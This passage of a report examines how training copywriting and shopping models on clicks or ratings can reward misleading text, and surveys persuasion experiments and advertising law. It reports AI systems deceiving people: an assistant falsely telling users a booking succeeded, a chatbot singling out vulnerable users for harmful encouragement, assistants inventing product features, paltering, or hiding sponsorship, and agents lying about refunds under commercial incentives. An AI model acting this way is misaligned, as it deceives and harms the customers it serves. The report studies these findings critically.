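Here $m'$ is the share of the tuned model's texts that are misleading. A reward advantage of $d$ multiplies the odds of a misleading text by $e^{d/\beta}$. The table starts from a misleading share of 2.3% before tuning. Its last column gives the reward model's predicted probability, from the Bradley-Terry formula, that a misleading text would beat an honest one if $\beta$ were 0.1.

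| $d/\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Misleading share after training | Expected wins for misleading texts, if $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.9% | 47.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 15% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 32% | 57.4% |

In the bottom row, misleading texts win only 57% of comparisons but end up as a third of what the model writes. An advantage that would be hard to detect in a single A/B test can therefore have a large effect after training. The first row shows that training on clicks makes exaggerated claims rarer if they put people off.

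These numbers are illustrative and don't represent any one experiment. Real texts in each group get a range of scores, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum.

Repeated training can compound the effect. Suppose a company trains a model, makes the result its new reference model and trains again with the same rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, $k$ such rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Three rounds with $d/\beta = 1$ would raise the misleading share from 2.3% to 32%, although each round looks mild. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores followed this pattern, but the true quality of the output was better after several rounds than after one round with a low $\beta$.

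### A test with simulated buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this kind of change in sales pitches. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing honest and safe behaviour. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, using 1,024 descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to write one paragraph that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

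The model wrote two pitches for each training product. Twenty simulated buyers read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the buyers, who each had a short biography and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch that most buyers chose. In the second, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the buyers' written thoughts. Neither method used clicks or an explicit KL penalty, so the formula above doesn't apply directly.

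A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the test pitches for misrepresentation. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials". After training with text feedback, it advertised soft, flexible silicone, which the product description doesn't mention.

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The table gives the share of pitches that GPT-4o flagged, with the standard deviation over three runs of the check in brackets. "Chosen" is how often simulated buyers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, so 50% means no gain.

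| Audience and model | Untrained: flagged | Rejection fine-tuning: flagged | Chosen | Text feedback: flagged | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Qwen | 0.91% (0.20) | 1.43% (0.20) | 50.1% | 1.27% (0.26) | 50.5% |
| Biographies, Llama | 2.28% (0.45) | 2.41% (0.23) | 56.3% | 2.60% (0.11) | 55.9% |
| Demographics, Qwen | 1.17% (0.17) | 1.27% (0.17) | 54.0% | 1.23% (0.20) | 57.8% |
| Demographics, Llama | 2.44% (0.35) | 2.70% (0.41) | 58.8% | 3.58% (0.39) | 57.1% |

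The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 percentage points and the share of its marketing flagged as deceptive by 5.7% in relative terms. The 14.0% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, came with text feedback. The largest relative rise was Qwen's, at 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%.

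In a test of 1,024 products, about 15 of Qwen's pitches were flagged after training, up from about 9, and about 27 of Llama's, up from about 23. If training had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as Qwen's about 27% of the time, and one at least as wide as Llama's about 64%. An experiment would need roughly 6,700 independent texts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as Qwen's at the usual 5% threshold, and about 36,000 for a change as large as Llama's. Comparing pitches for the same product might reduce these numbers somewhat.

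The standard deviations in the table make the results look more certain than they are. They measure only how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied from run to run, not how much the results might change with other products or a new round of training. Llama's 14% rise also depends heavily on one low run of the untrained model. The untrained model's three runs gave 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, and the trained model's gave 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%.

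The second audience adds some support, because the flagged share rose in all eight comparisons between a trained and an untrained model, though pairs of comparisons share a baseline and so aren't independent. The untrained models hadn't learned from either audience, so their rates should have been the same in both halves of the experiment, but untrained Qwen's rate was 0.91% in one half and 1.17% in the other. That difference is half as large as the biggest effect of training on Qwen. On average, the share rose from about 1.7% to 2.1%, which suggests a small rise but doesn't establish one, since chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 16% of the time.

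The results also don't show a consistent tradeoff between honesty and sales. Qwen's flagged pitches increased most in a case where its sales barely grew, and there was almost no increase in flagged pitches when it gained the most sales.

The check's accuracy is also uncertain. El and Zou compared it with human judgments on 20 sales pitches. It flagged eight of the ten that people considered misleading and none of the ten they considered acceptable. Ten acceptable pitches are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, and even a low rate matters when nearly all pitches are acceptable. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1 acceptable pitch in 100, those errors would account for more than 40% of the flags on untrained Llama's pitches.

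El and Zou then tested whether real people shared the simulated buyers' preferences. They showed paid participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. One description in each pair came from untrained Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Their p-value of 0.00016 understates the uncertainty because it treats the choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs.

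This is fairly good evidence that training on simulated buyers makes copy more appealing to people, but it isn't evidence that people prefer misleading copy. At a rate of 2.6%, GPT-4o would flag only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions, so most of the advantage must have come from descriptions it would pass.

El and Zou found a clearer change when they trained models to write social media posts that get likes. With text feedback and the biographical audience, the share of Qwen's posts containing numbers that weren't in the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, more than chance would explain. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the same kind of reward can apparently push two similar models in opposite directions.

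### Ratings reward misleading text too

Human ratings, the usual basis for preference tuning, have a similar weakness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them and a bonus for judging correctly.

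The training barely improved the answers, but it made the evaluators more likely to approve them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. The model got better at defending wrong answers, for example by selecting or inventing evidence. Current models are far more capable, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows that careful, paid readers can also reward misleading text.

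In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to advertising, in which a shopping assistant answered questions about whether a product had a feature the customer wanted. They gave the assistant information showing that the product had the feature, information showing that it didn't, or no information either way. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training on satisfaction ratings from another language model playing the customer.

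When the assistant had no information, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it could see that the feature was missing, the figures were 11.8% and 67.9%. A separate multiple-choice test suggested that training hadn't made the assistant much worse at judging what was true, but had mainly weakened the link between what it believed and what it told customers.

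The most harmful statements after training were often literally true. Liang and colleagues measured paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. They scored purchases from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Paltering lowered a customer's score by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Unverified claims lowered it by between 0.5 and 0.6 both before and after.

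These changes are far larger than those in *Moloch's Bargain*, and the difference in tasks helps explain why. A customer who asks whether a television has 8K resolution wants to hear "yes", but the honest answer may be "no". The writer of a sales pitch can choose what to mention, and most products have some true selling point. Copywriting is more like the shopping assistant's task when the advertiser asks the writer to promote a particular benefit that the product lacks.

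In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the trained assistant told them that the booking had succeeded. When the team used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of making one.

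In another task, users asked a chatbot for support with personal problems, and only 2% of them gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot recognised those users from their background information and gave them such encouragement, but behaved normally with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. AdLlama rewrites an advertiser's text without information about the individual reader, so it can't single people out, but a system that wrote a different advertisement for each reader might be able to.

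### What clicks add

A developer can tell paid raters to check claims against the product page and mark down anything unsupported, but nobody can give those instructions to people scrolling through Facebook. A click also records less than a rating does. A reader who is annoyed by an exaggerated headline and one who doesn't notice it both appear in the data as an impression without a click.

A large number of clicks can reveal preferences too weak to show up among a few hundred raters. Training amplifies these preferences, so more data can make a model better at using misleading wording as well as useful wording. However, clicks come from real people who could have ignored the advertisement, whereas much of the evidence on ratings comes from language models playing customers, and the models' preferences may differ from people's.

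Language models can make false claims before they are trained on clicks. The untrained models in *Moloch's Bargain* already wrote pitches that GPT-4o flagged, and a commercial instruction alone can be enough to produce deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested this with 18 models in simulated customer service. In one case, a customer was owed a refund to a bank card, while a private note to the model said that card refunds would count against its performance record but didn't mention lying.

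Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model what the customer was entitled to, and they scored only the cases in which it answered correctly, so a false denial was unlikely to be an honest mistake. With the incentive alone, models made false claims in about 24% of conversations on average. When the prompt explicitly told them to deceive, the average was about 69%. Without a conflicting incentive, each of the 16 models with reported results made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations.

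The models varied widely around these averages. With the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims, Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in more than half of its conversations. A company's choice of model could therefore matter more than whether it trains that model on clicks.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that ended as the company wanted. Its rate of false claims went from 51% to 52%, which is no clear change. This is only weak evidence that commercial rewards are harmless, because just 10% of the untrained model's conversations had ended as the company wanted, which left few examples to learn from. Training on conversations in which the customer got what they were owed reduced the rate to 40%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 3 to 18 percentage points.

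## How persuasive model-written copy is, and by what means

An advertiser can remove false claims from model-written copy and lose little if the copy persuades people by telling them useful things. But if it persuades them mainly through the false claims, every check on the copy will reduce sales.

Few field tests compare model-written advertising text with human text. AdLlama's 6.7% gain in click-through rate was relative to another language model. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) notes that the model-written marketing emails in the *Causal Alignment* experiment got 33% more clicks than emails by human experts. The other large field tests used images.

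### Field tests of AI-made advertisements

Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared image advertisements made by human experts, versions of those images altered by AI, and advertisements AI made from scratch, all on Google's display network of websites and apps. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that the advertisements AI made from scratch had a click-through rate up to 19% higher than the experts' advertisements, while the altered ones did no better than the originals. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern using lab experiments and existing data.

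The field test was small, with 105,999 impressions according to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, by the marketing company Dataiads. If each kind of advertisement got a third of these and had a click-through rate of around 0.7%, the experts' advertisements would have had about 250 clicks, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to about 40%.

Advertisements labelled as made or edited by AI had a click-through rate 31.5% lower than unlabelled human-made ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If this figure and the 19% gain for unlabelled AI-made advertisements apply to the same advertisements, then for every 100 clicks on a human-made one, the AI-made one got 119 without the label and about 69 with it, so the label itself cut clicks by about 42%. An advertiser who adds the label, by choice or because the law requires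 it, therefore loses clicks by being honest about something other than the product.

A much larger study, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), found no average advantage for AI images. It used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. The full dataset covers more than 16 billion impressions, but the comparison uses only 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million impressions. Each advertiser had launched human-made and AI-made images on the same day, in the same campaign and with the same landing page.

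Across all these advertisements, AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76% and human-made images 0.65%. When Exner and colleagues compared only images launched together and adjusted for other features, the AI images did about 4% worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% worse to 6% better. The AI images' higher overall rate probably came from differences between campaigns.

Results varied widely around the average. Exner and colleagues asked five people to judge whether each image looked AI-made. Among images that looked definitely human-made, AI images had a click-through rate about 33% higher than human ones, but among those that looked definitely AI-made, their rate was about 21% lower. Nobody randomised how artificial the images looked, so poor image quality may explain some of this gap.

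Not much of this carries over to text. Taboola's tool also wrote captions, using the now old GPT-3.5, and these got an estimated 11% fewer clicks, but the interval, from 41% fewer to 34% more, is too wide to be useful. The poor results for altered images probably don't apply to text, since The Decoder notes that text models often do better when they edit existing copy. The penalty for AI labels may also be smaller for text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

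The image studies measured clicks and did not measure the accuracy of the advertisements. In presenting the Taboola study, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues show two advertisements that both say unsold gazebos are selling "almost for nothing". The comparison shows which picture drew more people to that claim, but not whether the claim was true.

### Property descriptions written from listing data

AI Realtor, a system Yang describes in the dissertation, comes closer to testing whether accurate copy can win. It writes descriptions of homes for sale from listing data such as price, floor area and number of bedrooms. A neural network predicts which selling points suit the home, such as good light or convenient transport. The system favours points that match the buyer's stated preferences or are rare among similar homes. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes the text.

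About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of home descriptions. They could see photographs and basic facts about the home, but not who or what had written each description. Yang converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A writer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

| Writer | Elo rating |
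|---|---|
| Professional estate agents | 947 |
| GPT-4o with the listing data | 1052 |
| GPT-4o with predicted selling points, not personalised | 1151 |
| Full AI Realtor system | 1318 |

The ratings imply that the full system should beat the professionals 89% of the time, but Yang reports a win rate of 70%, so the ratings may exaggerate its lead. In a separate test, GPT-4o polished the professionals' descriptions before they were compared with AI Realtor's. AI Realtor still won 254 of the 336 comparisons, lost 51 and tied 31, so smoother prose doesn't explain its advantage.

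Yang also had GPT-4o and human annotators check each description for invented facts by comparing it with the listing on price, floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, address and a list of highlights. AI Realtor was more accurate than the professionals on the numbers and about as accurate on the rest. Some of the professionals' errors came from rounding, such as "nearly 2,000" square feet for a home of 1,828.

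The checks miss much of what makes the copy persuasive. The selling points are unverified predictions, which are right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. The network learned them from descriptions that estate agents wrote, so a high score means only that an agent would probably make the claim about a similar home. One generated description of a $110,000 flat mentions "proactive security measures" and a "strong sense of community". Claims like these could be false and still pass, because the check on highlights mainly tested for reasonable overlap with the listing.

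Copy with accurate figures can therefore beat professional copy, at least with readers choosing between two descriptions. Yang did not test copy made only of verified claims, so it is still unclear whether that would win. Yang also did not test a version that was free to exaggerate, which would have shown how much persuasiveness the copy lost by being accurate.

### A shopping assistant with books to promote

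In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. For each person, the software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

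Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
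| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give about 20%. Switching from search to chat made little difference, and almost all of the increase came from telling the model to persuade. But the search page had no persuasive copy, so the experiment doesn't compare a model with a human copywriter.

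The assistants promoted sponsored books mostly without outright lies. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, but clear fabrication only 3 points more often. They also added warnings and caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end with the choice of a sponsored book, but the assistants chose their own tactics, so Salvi and colleagues can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

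A fact-checker would find little to correct in such a conversation. An ordinary advertisement can't work this way, because its writer doesn't control how the shop describes competing products. The 61% figure is therefore a better guide to what a shop's own assistant could do than to what a headline could.

The assistant that had to hide its aim personalised its praise less and gave the other books fewer flat descriptions. It was less persuasive, but people still chose a sponsored book nearly twice as often as with the search page.

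The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points. That could be chance, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The content of a disclosure may matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 political issues in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on every issue, while a label had a small estimated effect.

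### Evidence from political persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion are further from advertising, but they are larger, and some include detailed fact-checking. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

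Models persuade partly through conversation, which most advertisements don't offer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 people in the UK how far they agreed with a political statement, on a 100-point scale, before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The written messages still moved opinion by about 7 points, but most advertising copy is much shorter.

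In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were also more persuasive than elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

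The models' main advantage seems to be how much they write. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only matched the debaters. A model writing a 20-word headline can't use this advantage, so its lead over a good copywriter is probably smaller.

### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates. With open models, this moved opinion a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Prompting a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were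 accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

False claims could be the reason these models persuaded more people, or a side effect of making more claims. To test this, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.7 points, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.3. Because the increase in false claims was small, the test is weak evidence about a model that lies constantly. Across all the experiments, though, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

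The 2026 experiments suggest that listeners mostly don't notice the difference between true and false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

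False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a company that wants honest copy can replace a false claim with a true one and expect a similar effect. But if readers aren't less likely to click on ads with false claims, a model trained on clicks won't learn to avoid them.

Training can make models more accurate without making them measurably less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and persuasiveness hardly changed.

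### Personalised messages

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether a message written for one person is more persuasive than a good message written for everyone. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological traits were more persuasive, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for political messages matched to readers' characteristics. Yang notes that the two studies had similar designs.

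The 2025 experiments were far larger and found a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Averaged over all methods, personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Asking the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times as much.

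Personalisation may do more for products, because people want different things from them. A parent of a toddler and a parent of a teenager need different sizes of rain jacket, and it is useful to tell each of them about the right one. AI Realtor's rating rose by 167 points when it used buyers' preferences and highlighted rare features. Yang also rated a version without the rare features and reports that each addition raised the rating, but doesn't claim that every step was statistically significant. In the book experiment, readers were also more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant personalised its praise of those books more. The sponsored books were picked at random, so at least some of that personalisation must have meant finding a reason why the reader would enjoy whatever the shop wanted to sell.

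### What honesty is likely to cost

The 2025 data allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect would be lost without inaccurate claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and about 6.6 of them were inaccurate. If all claims count equally, deleting the inaccurate ones would reduce the effect by about 2 points out of 15.9, or an eighth. In an average conversation, with fewer claims and fewer errors, it would reduce the effect by about 3%. Replacing the inaccurate claims with accurate ones should reduce it very little.

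An advertisement has room for only two or three claims, and one of them may decide the sale. If a jacket has taped seams and stayed dry for three hours in a test, the shop can replace "fully waterproof" with those facts and probably lose few sales. If the jacket leaks, no true claim will be as persuasive to a parent who wants to keep a child dry. Honesty therefore reduces sales mainly for sellers whose products lack what buyers are looking for, and buyers would have regretted many of those lost purchases.

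How much the advertiser loses also depends on which outcome it counts. A click shows curiosity, and people can state a preference without spending anything, but a purchase takes money. Salvi and colleagues measured something close to a purchase by letting participants exchange the book they had picked for $1. The persuasive assistant nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, but it didn't make people more willing to give up the dollar to keep their book. Only 30% to 39% of participants in each group kept theirs, with no clear difference between the groups, although the books cost $7.40 on average.

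The sponsors could still gain a great deal. If people kept sponsored books at the same rate as other books, about 35%, around 21% of participants ended up with one after talking to the persuasive assistant, compared with 8% after using the search page. The persuasion moved sales from some publishers to others without increasing the total. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of the participants who had talked to a persuasive assistant switched from the book to the dollar.

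These effects also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to donate. Clicks measure an advertisement's effect when it is strongest, while returns and repeat purchases depend more on the product. An honest advertisement could therefore get a tenth fewer clicks and still earn the shop as much, if most of the lost clicks would have led to no sale or to a return.

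## What the law counts as a misleading advertisement

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all forbid advertisements that are likely to mislead people about something that matters to their choice. Their laws give the same result for most lines of copy, but they differ in what a regulator has to prove.

### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In a policy statement that two of its commissioners opposed, the FTC (1983) set out the test for deception that it still uses. For a line of copy, the test comes down to four steps:

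1. List everything the whole advertisement would lead its audience to believe, including what it implies and any false belief that an omission would leave.
2. Strike out beliefs that no reasonable member of that audience would form.
3. Check the remaining beliefs against the facts.
4. For each false belief, decide whether it is likely to affect what people do about the product. If it is, the advertisement is deceptive.

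The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement actually deceived anyone.

Lawyers call the result of the first step the net impression. The label on Listerine mouthwash once had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that, together, the two phrases implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. The same reasoning applies to "Three hours dry" above a photograph of a mountain storm. If the implied meaning isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC may need outside evidence, such as a survey. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts on sale in Alaska because nobody had shown that shoppers assumed Alaskans had made them by hand.

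An advertiser doesn't have to list every drawback. An omission is deceptive only if it leaves people with a false belief, but that belief can come from the sale itself, because offering a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. A shop that sells a rain jacket without disclosing that the coating comes off after five washes could be deceptive even if its copy never mentions rain.

The second step protects advertisers from far-fetched readings. An advertiser may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even though a few people might think it comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and an ad that misleads a significant minority counts as misleading. If copy has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one.

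When an advertiser targets a group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It expects terminally ill people to be more susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures, and doctors to read prescription drug advertisements with more knowledge than other people. If a system writes different copy for different audiences, each version therefore has to pass this test for its own audience.

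Relying on a landing page to correct a headline is risky, because people may read only the headline, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if buyers learn the truth before they pay. The FTC once accepted that the body of an advertisement corrected its headline, but that advertisement was for a contest that nobody could enter without reading the text. A money-back guarantee is no defence, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

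The fourth step is materiality, meaning whether the information is likely to affect people's choices. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and that claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics usually are too. A company that trains its language model on clicks may also create evidence against itself. If its A/B tests show that adding "waterproof" raises the click-through rate, the company will find it hard to argue that the word didn't affect people's choices.

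### Where puffery ends

The FTC generally doesn't pursue subjective claims about things like taste and appearance, or puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. "The jacket puddles have nightmares about" is safe, but "the driest jacket you can buy" is riskier because a parent could take it as a comparison with other jackets.

Context can turn vague praise into a factual claim. One company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC rejected the defence because the advertisement also made grossly exaggerated claims, which the phrase made more believable. A list of permitted superlatives therefore would not reliably filter model-written copy.

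The FTC is also more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie about them. This caution is less likely to apply to vitamins, because buyers can't easily judge whether they work.

### Evidence before publication

An advertising claim can be illegal in the United States even if it later turns out to be true. Most objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, so making such a claim without grounds misleads people. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC requires advertisers and advertising agencies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it.

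How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the ad's wording. If the copy includes a phrase such as "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", the FTC expects the advertiser to have at least the level of proof advertised. If the copy doesn't mention or imply any particular support, the advertiser needs a reasonable basis for the claim. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect.

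A copywriting model can create a legal problem by adding a single word. Suppose a shop owner has worn a jacket in the rain for an afternoon and writes that it "keeps off a shower". That experience might be enough to support the claim. If the model changes the line to "lab-tested to keep off a shower", the owner needs a laboratory test to support it.

Health claims need stronger support, which the FTC calls "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Under its 2022 guidance, this generally means randomised controlled trials on people, as Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023) explains. It is less clear how strictly the FTC will apply this. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), the agency later said that not every health claim needs a trial. In a case against the drug company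 Bayer, a court had also sided with the company and rejected a strict version of the standard. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* recounts that the FTC's expert wanted a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trial of the full product, while two experts for Bayer thought the company's evidence adequate.

A company that builds a copywriting system should still plan for the stricter reading. A human writer might weigh the evidence for one vitamin, but a model that writes for thousands of supplements needs a rule, and a wrong guess about the standard would affect the ads for all of them.

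### Endorsements and fake reviews

Copywriting models can write convincing testimonials. If a model adds "My two boys stayed dry all week!" to an ad and signs it with a customer's name, it may have invented both the customer and the experience.

The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how the deception test applies to endorsements. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and an advertiser can't use a customer's words to make a claim that it couldn't lawfully make itself. If a shop quotes a customer who got a free jacket from it, it normally has to disclose the gift.

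A separate FTC rule has applied to fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024. It bans businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, including those written by AI. A business that buys fake reviews, or publishes fake testimonials from someone else, breaks the rule if it knew or should have known they were fake.

The rule also lets the FTC seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, whereas the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. A shop that has a model write 100 fake testimonials could owe far more than its profit on the jackets.

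### The European Union's directive

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers advertising as well as the sale itself. Each member state has written it into national law. To apply it to a line of copy, work through these questions and stop at the first "yes":

1. Is the practice on the directive's list of practices that are always unfair?
2. Does the copy contain false information, or could its overall presentation deceive the average consumer even though the facts are correct?
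3. Does it leave out, hide or obscure information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision?
4. Does it use harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly limits people's freedom to choose?
5. Does it fall short of the care and honesty that people can reasonably expect from a trader in that field?

A "yes" to the first question is enough on its own. For the others, the practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that deciding to enter a shop counts, and the European Commission's guidance also includes clicking on a link. A headline that misleads people into clicking can therefore break the law even if nobody buys anything.

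The list of practices that are always unfair began with 31 entries. It includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time to rush people into a decision, calling a product free when people have to pay more than the cost of responding and delivery, and falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. The EU added fake reviews in 2019. Further additions, due to apply from 27 September 2026, include false claims about how long a product will last and general environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly", that the trader can't back up with recognised excellent performance.

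The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is a legal standard, so judges can apply it without survey evidence. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that such a person can have cognitive biases that affect their decisions. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only a recognisable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts assess its effect on the average member of that group.

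Copy that pressures people can count as an aggressive practice if it uses undue influence. The directive defines undue influence narrowly, as using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. "Don't be the parent whose child turns up soaked" is unpleasant, but a shop selling jackets has little power over parents. A debt adviser who wrote in a similar tone to people about to lose their homes would have much more power over them.

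Like the FTC, the EU allows puffery. The directive permits the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements that people aren't meant to take literally. Courts and authorities can demand evidence for factual claims and treat the claims as inaccurate if the trader doesn't supply it. A shop that publishes a claim before it has evidence is therefore taking a risk in Europe too.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

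Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
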